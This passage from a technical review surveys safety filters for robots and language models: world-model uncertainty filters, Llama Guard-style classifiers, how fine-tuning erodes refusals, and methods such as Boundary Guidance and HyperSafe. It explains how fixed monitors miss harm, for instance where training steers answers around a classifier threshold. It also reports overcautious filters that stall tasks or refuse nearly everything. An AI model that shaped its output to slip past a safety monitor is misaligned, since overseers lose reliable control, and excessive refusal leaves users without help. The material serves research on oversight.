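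The failure counts exclude any failures during the initial data collection, when a separate controller ran without a filter for 30,000 steps on the cart and 4 million on the walker. Each filter training run took about 40 minutes for the cart and 7 hours for the walker. Retraining this filter, like retraining the robot hand's, therefore suits a policy that changes only occasionally.

The experiments also kept the dynamics fixed. If a joint failed, as in MESA's tests, the training data would still include recordings from the intact robot. The ensemble's models could then make closely matching predictions that are wrong for the damaged robot. This is also an inference, but a similar failure has appeared in camera-based filters.

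### A changed robot in ordinary-looking images

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as normal in a slippery zone that was absent from the recordings. UNISafe's uncertainty was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

This happened because u depends only on the present latent state and the proposed action, and both were familiar. Every network in the ensemble had learned the old dynamics, so if the car used to move 5 cm per step and now moved 7.5 cm, they would all still predict 5 cm. u compares these predictions only with one another, not with the car's actual movement. The filter could miss a worn brake or a heavier load in the same way if the images looked normal.

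Disagreement can also be low when the model is wrong about an unchanged system. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that long simulated runs in a common type of world model drift towards familiar latent states. The ensemble's uncertainty then shrinks while the gap between the simulation and reality grows.

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the prediction error at every step by comparing the latent state predicted one step earlier with the one the encoder derives from the new image. It then uses the lowest safety value within a certain radius of the next prediction, instead of the value at the prediction itself. The filter sets the radius so that at most a certain share of past errors exceed it. This share starts at 0.2, falls by 0.04 after each error larger than the radius, and rises by 0.01 after each smaller one, so in the long run about one error in five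 exceeds the radius. The radius has a fixed upper limit so that the search doesn't reach latent states that correspond to nothing real.

In the slippery zone, the measured error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. The method also helped a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When Cao and Bansal fed the filters images that were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier filter. When they made the arm jerk the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also prevented many failures, because the sudden action itself was unfamiliar.

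UNISafe was sometimes too cautious. In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, it had the fewest failures of all the filters after Cao and Bansal altered the model's timing or delayed its images. But it often treated the arm's situation as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled before finishing.

Comparing predictions with observations might also reveal that a shared encoder has changed, because the old world model would fail to predict the new encoder's outputs. Widening the search would not repair the filter in that case, since its value function would still receive the wrong inputs. The comparison also can't detect a change until at least one prediction has been wrong, which would be too late for the car that first brakes on the wet road 10 m from the wall.

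## Language models: separate safety classifiers around a model that is fine-tuned

Like the robot engineers, developers of language models often fine-tune the model that writes the answers and use a separate classifier to check its answers. Llama Guard, a series of classifiers from Meta, labels a conversation safe or unsafe, and the program around it can replace an unsafe answer with a refusal. The language model is the task policy, the classifier is the monitor and the refusal is the fallback.

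### Text, consequences and refusal

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe this correspondence in control-theory terms. The state is the model's observations and past outputs, and the action is its next piece of text. The dynamics are difficult to model. Adding a sentence changes the conversation in a perfectly predictable way, but the harm comes later, when a person follows the advice or a program executes the command, and nobody has equations for that. There is also no distance to measure, as there was between the car and the wall, because the same sentence about a drug's lethal dose can protect a patient or help a poisoner. Developers therefore train the classifier on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

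A chatbot is easier to filter than the braking car in one respect, because it can refuse at any point in a conversation and the refusal itself usually does no harm, whereas the car had to keep enough room to stop. The filter's safety therefore depends almost entirely on whether the classifier recognises harmful text.

An agent that acts in the world doesn't always have this option. Pandya and colleagues tested language models that steered a simulated car between obstacles. A classifier modelled on Llama Guard could only stop the simulation when it detected danger, so it had the fewest crashes but no more successful drives than the models had without it. It had also learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it is often too late to steer away. Their own filter learned from each action's later outcomes and supplied a replacement action. It had the highest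 success rate with all three language models, although they had trained it only once. It reads text and doesn't use the models' weights, so it can be moved between models.

### How much trained-in safety fine-tuning removes

Most language models also learn to refuse harmful requests themselves, and this training can erode as the grid-world agents' caution did. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers, and then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful prompts. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with LoRA, the usual low-rank correction. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

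| Model and method | Harmful answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 69% | 55% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74% | 70% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74% | 74% | 72% |

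The training that produced the sharp rise to 75.4% also lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by 14 points, and few developers would deploy a model damaged that much. The LoRA rows are a better guide to careful fine-tuning. They show little or no erosion after 100 examples and, for Llama, a great deal after 5,000.

Other experiments also give mixed results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the last pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. Wang,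 Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, likewise found that ordinary harmless data reduced safety comparatively little, but that the reduction was much greater when training taught a model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused.

Fine-tuning for agent work can have a similar effect. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that it made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), harmless examples of tool use raised the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%.

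Fine-tuning seems to weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful prompts rather than its ability to recognise them. Guo and colleagues reversed the effect of 100 ordinary examples with 10 safety examples, which reduced harmful answers to 0%. For one version of Llama, starting each answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in a model's internal activations after fine-tuning. A filter that reads those activations could therefore still detect a harmful prompt that the model no longer refuses.

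### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

The erosion described so far came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead lets the model write its own answers and gives a reward of 1 when a program confirms that the answer is correct. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, Amazon, 2025) compared six RLVR models with the models they started from, using five sets of harmful prompts. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points, whereas it rose by 25 points for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

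However, the average obscures the fact that harmful answers became more common in four of the six RLVR models. The other two started from a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest set, and training reduced that share. In the four, the share rose by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest rise was in the only RLVR model with 32 billion parameters, which can be compared directly with the two supervised models because all three started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

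| Model | Harmful answers, largest prompt set | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| RLVR | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| Supervised: OpenThinker | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| Supervised: s1.1 | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The RLVR model stayed much safer, but it also learned much less mathematics, so this comparison doesn't show whether the method or the smaller amount of learning made the difference. A 7-billion-parameter RLVR model improved from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%. But it started from a model without instruction tuning, so it probably had less trained-in safety to lose.

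Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. RLVR subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each way of answering by w = e^(g/β), where g is its chance of earning the reward. If s is the chance that a way of answering is safe, the overall chance of a safe answer changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

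with both averages taken under the starting model. Suppose β = 1, and a model uses two ways of answering equally often, one that always earns the reward and one that never does. Training raises the share of the rewarded way from 50% to 73%. If both are safe 90% of the time, nothing changes. If the rewarded way is safe 80% of the time and the other always, the overall chance of a safe answer falls from 90% to 85%.

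This explanation is limited because it treats every prompt separately. A mathematics reward does not score answers to a request for a weapon, so the formula predicts no change in those answers. But the same weights produce the answers to both prompts, and shared weights are how training on one part of a task damaged behaviour elsewhere in the apple-fetching example. Cho and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence than their theorem. They suggest that RLVR often causes little erosion, which fits the smaller policy changes found in *RL's Razor*, but a developer would still have to test each model.

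### A fixed classifier and a changing model

A classifier that reads only text shares no weights with the language model, so fine-tuning the model can't change the classifier, but it does change the text the classifier receives. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions. The model began to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A filter that made the same error would block them, and a researcher who used such a classifier to measure safety would mistake the model's loss of ability for a loss of safety.

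Fine-tuning the classifier as well can weaken it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three safety classifiers on 2,000 Alpaca examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero, and its outputs became incoherent. This test used only 20 prompts and counted refusals by keyword, which is a poor way to measure classifiers. Llama Guard scored only 5% even before fine-tuning. A larger test of WildGuard found a smaller effect, with successful attacks rising from 9.2% to 17.1%. Alpaca contains no safety classification examples, so these results are mainly a warning against updating a filter on the task policy's data.

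### Boundary Guidance: keeping answers away from the classifier's threshold

Developers can also train the language model to avoid being blocked, as some robot policies learn to avoid interventions. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this can make a filtered system less reliable. Suppose the classifier gives each answer a probability t of being unsafe, and the filter blocks answers with t of 0.5 or more. Suppose the scores are also calibrated, so that 90 of every 100 answers scored 0.9 are unsafe. The filter blocks all 100, including the 10 that are safe. If training moves the model's answers to a score of 0.45, the filter lets all 100 through, and 45 are unsafe. If training moves them only to 0.55, the filter still blocks all 100, 45 of them needlessly. Both kinds of error are most common near the threshold, yet a reward that only penalises t increases with every step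 down from 0.9.

Ball and Haupt's model of the whole system counts the user's benefit u from an answer, a cost of 1 for showing an unsafe one and a cost λ for blocking a safe one. The expected value of an answer is

$$\begin{cases}u-t & \text{if the filter shows it } (t<\tau)\\ -\lambda(1-t) & \text{if the filter blocks it } (t\ge\tau)\end{cases}$$

where τ is the threshold. With u = 1, λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the value is 0.95 at t = 0.05 and 0.55 at t = 0.45. It drops to −0.45 at t = 0.55, then recovers to −0.05 at t = 0.95. An answer that is clearly safe is still best, but a clearly unsafe one is better than a borderline one because the filter will reliably catch it.

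Boundary Guidance, their training method, turns this into a reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}u-t & \text{if } t<0.5\\ u+t & \text{if } t\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

A separate reward model estimates u, the helpfulness of the answer. Strictly speaking, the lower line should contain t − 1. Without the −1, a clearly unsafe answer earns one point more than an equally helpful answer that is clearly safe. A second version of the reward uses only the classifier and keeps the −1, so clearly safe and clearly unsafe answers both earn 0 and an answer at the threshold earns −0.5.

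Ball and Haupt fine-tuned four models by reinforcement learning on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of attempts to bypass safety training, harmful questions and ordinary requests. Llama Guard 2 supplied t and stayed fixed. They then used 1,000 new prompts to compare each filtered system before and after training. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Helpfulness: before | Full reward | Classifier only | Harmfulness: before | Full reward | Classifier only |
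|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Harmfulness fell for every model with both rewards, and the larger models lost little or no helpfulness. With the classifier-only reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, which scores well on safety but makes the model useless.

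These results show that a developer can fine-tune a model to work better with a fixed classifier, but not that the improvement came from avoiding the threshold. Ball and Haupt did not train a model only to lower t, and that simpler reward might have worked as well. They also don't report how the scores changed during training.

A third reward relied too much on the filter. It encouraged openly unsafe answers to prompts that the classifier flagged as unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch them easily. The filter blocked 305 answers from the 14-billion-parameter model instead of 33, but it missed some. Harmfulness nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27, because the model's own refusals had been preventing harm that the classifier could not.

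Boundary Guidance also depends on the classifier being right when it is confident. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that this may not be good enough when the stakes are very high. Training can make the problem worse, because calibration measured on the old model's answers may not hold for the new model's. If the classifier confidently scores some harmful answers as safe, the reward encourages the model to produce more of them, just as SQRL's penalty could lead a robot towards dangerous actions that its critic had scored as safe.

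### HyperSafe: a new filter for each fine-tuned model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed classifier with one made for each checkpoint, or saved version, of a fine-tuned model. The classifier is a side network, 3% to 4% of the size of the language model, that reads the model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. If the classifier's score reaches 0.5, the program returns a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual, with its weights unchanged.

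Reading activations takes little compute and uses what the model still represents about harm. But fine-tuning changes those activations, so a side network trained for one checkpoint may misclassify the activations of another. The same problem can arise when a world model's image encoder changes. Training a new side network for every checkpoint would solve this but would require safety data and time. Aliev and colleagues instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network.

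The hypernetwork identifies a checkpoint by a fingerprint. A program runs 50 prompts from the new task through the model and averages the activations at each layer l:

$$a_l=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}h_l(x_i)$$

Here h_l(x_i) is the activation vector at that layer after the last token of prompt x_i. The hypernetwork uses these averages to produce the side network's weights in a single pass, which takes under a minute on one graphics processor.

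To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues first fine-tuned copies of a language model on different datasets. They then trained a side network for each copy in the ordinary way, using about 7,000 prompts from a collection called BeaverTails and prompts from the copy's own task. From 18 pairs of model copies and side networks, the hypernetwork learned to produce weights close to those of the trained side networks and to make the resulting filter correctly label prompts as harmful or harmless. They tested it on models fine-tuned on four other datasets, then repeated this with different divisions of the data to cover 12 datasets in all.

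The table gives averages over those 12 datasets. OneShot is an existing method that repairs the model's own weights by training on one safety example.

| Model | Version | Task accuracy | Harmful answers: BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 47.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 69.3% | 22.4% | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| | Fine-tuned, OneShot | 54.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
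| | Fine-tuned, HyperSafe | 68.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Before fine-tuning | 53.4% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| | Fine-tuned | 73.0% | 19.2% | 18.6% | 30.8% |
| | Fine-tuned, OneShot | 66.6% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| | Fine-tuned, HyperSafe | 72.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

HyperSafe made the models safer than they had been before fine-tuning and kept far more of the new skill than OneShot did. LLaMA-3's accuracy fell by more than the average on two tasks, from 94.1% to 90.6% on classifying news articles and from 37.8% to 34.4% on Dolly, a set of general instructions. Since HyperSafe doesn't alter the answers it allows, these losses presumably come from refusing harmless prompts.

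Aliev and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4, a separate model with 12 billion parameters, missed 6.5% of AdvBench, 6.7% of HEx-PHI and 53.6% of BeaverTails. The comparison favours HyperSafe less than these figures suggest. Without any filter, the fine-tuned LLaMA models gave harmful answers 22.4% of the time on average, and adding a filter can't raise that rate. The 53.6% must therefore count prompts that Llama Guard let through, including many that the language model would have refused by itself. HyperSafe also had the advantage of having trained on other BeaverTails prompts.

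Aliev and colleagues did not test a side network on an unrelated checkpoint or train one side network for all checkpoints, so it is unclear how much matching to each checkpoint contributes. They did reuse side networks made for LoRA versions on fully fine-tuned versions of the same four tasks. Harmful answers stayed at or below 0.1%, so an exact match to the weights isn't necessary. A poor fingerprint mostly caused needless refusals. When the fingerprint used 10 prompts instead of 50, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 58.7%, but harmful answers did not increase.

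For a model that keeps adapting, the main advantage is speed, since a developer could generate a new side network after every round of fine-tuning, while the robot hand's filter took hours to retrain. But the hypernetwork must still have been trained on similar changes. When Aliev and colleagues left instruction-following datasets out of its training, harmful answers on four held-out tasks rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. HyperSafe also checks only the prompt, so it can't stop a harmful answer to a request that looks harmless, or a harmful action that an agent takes halfway through an ordinary task. A classifier that reads the model's outputs would still have to catch those.
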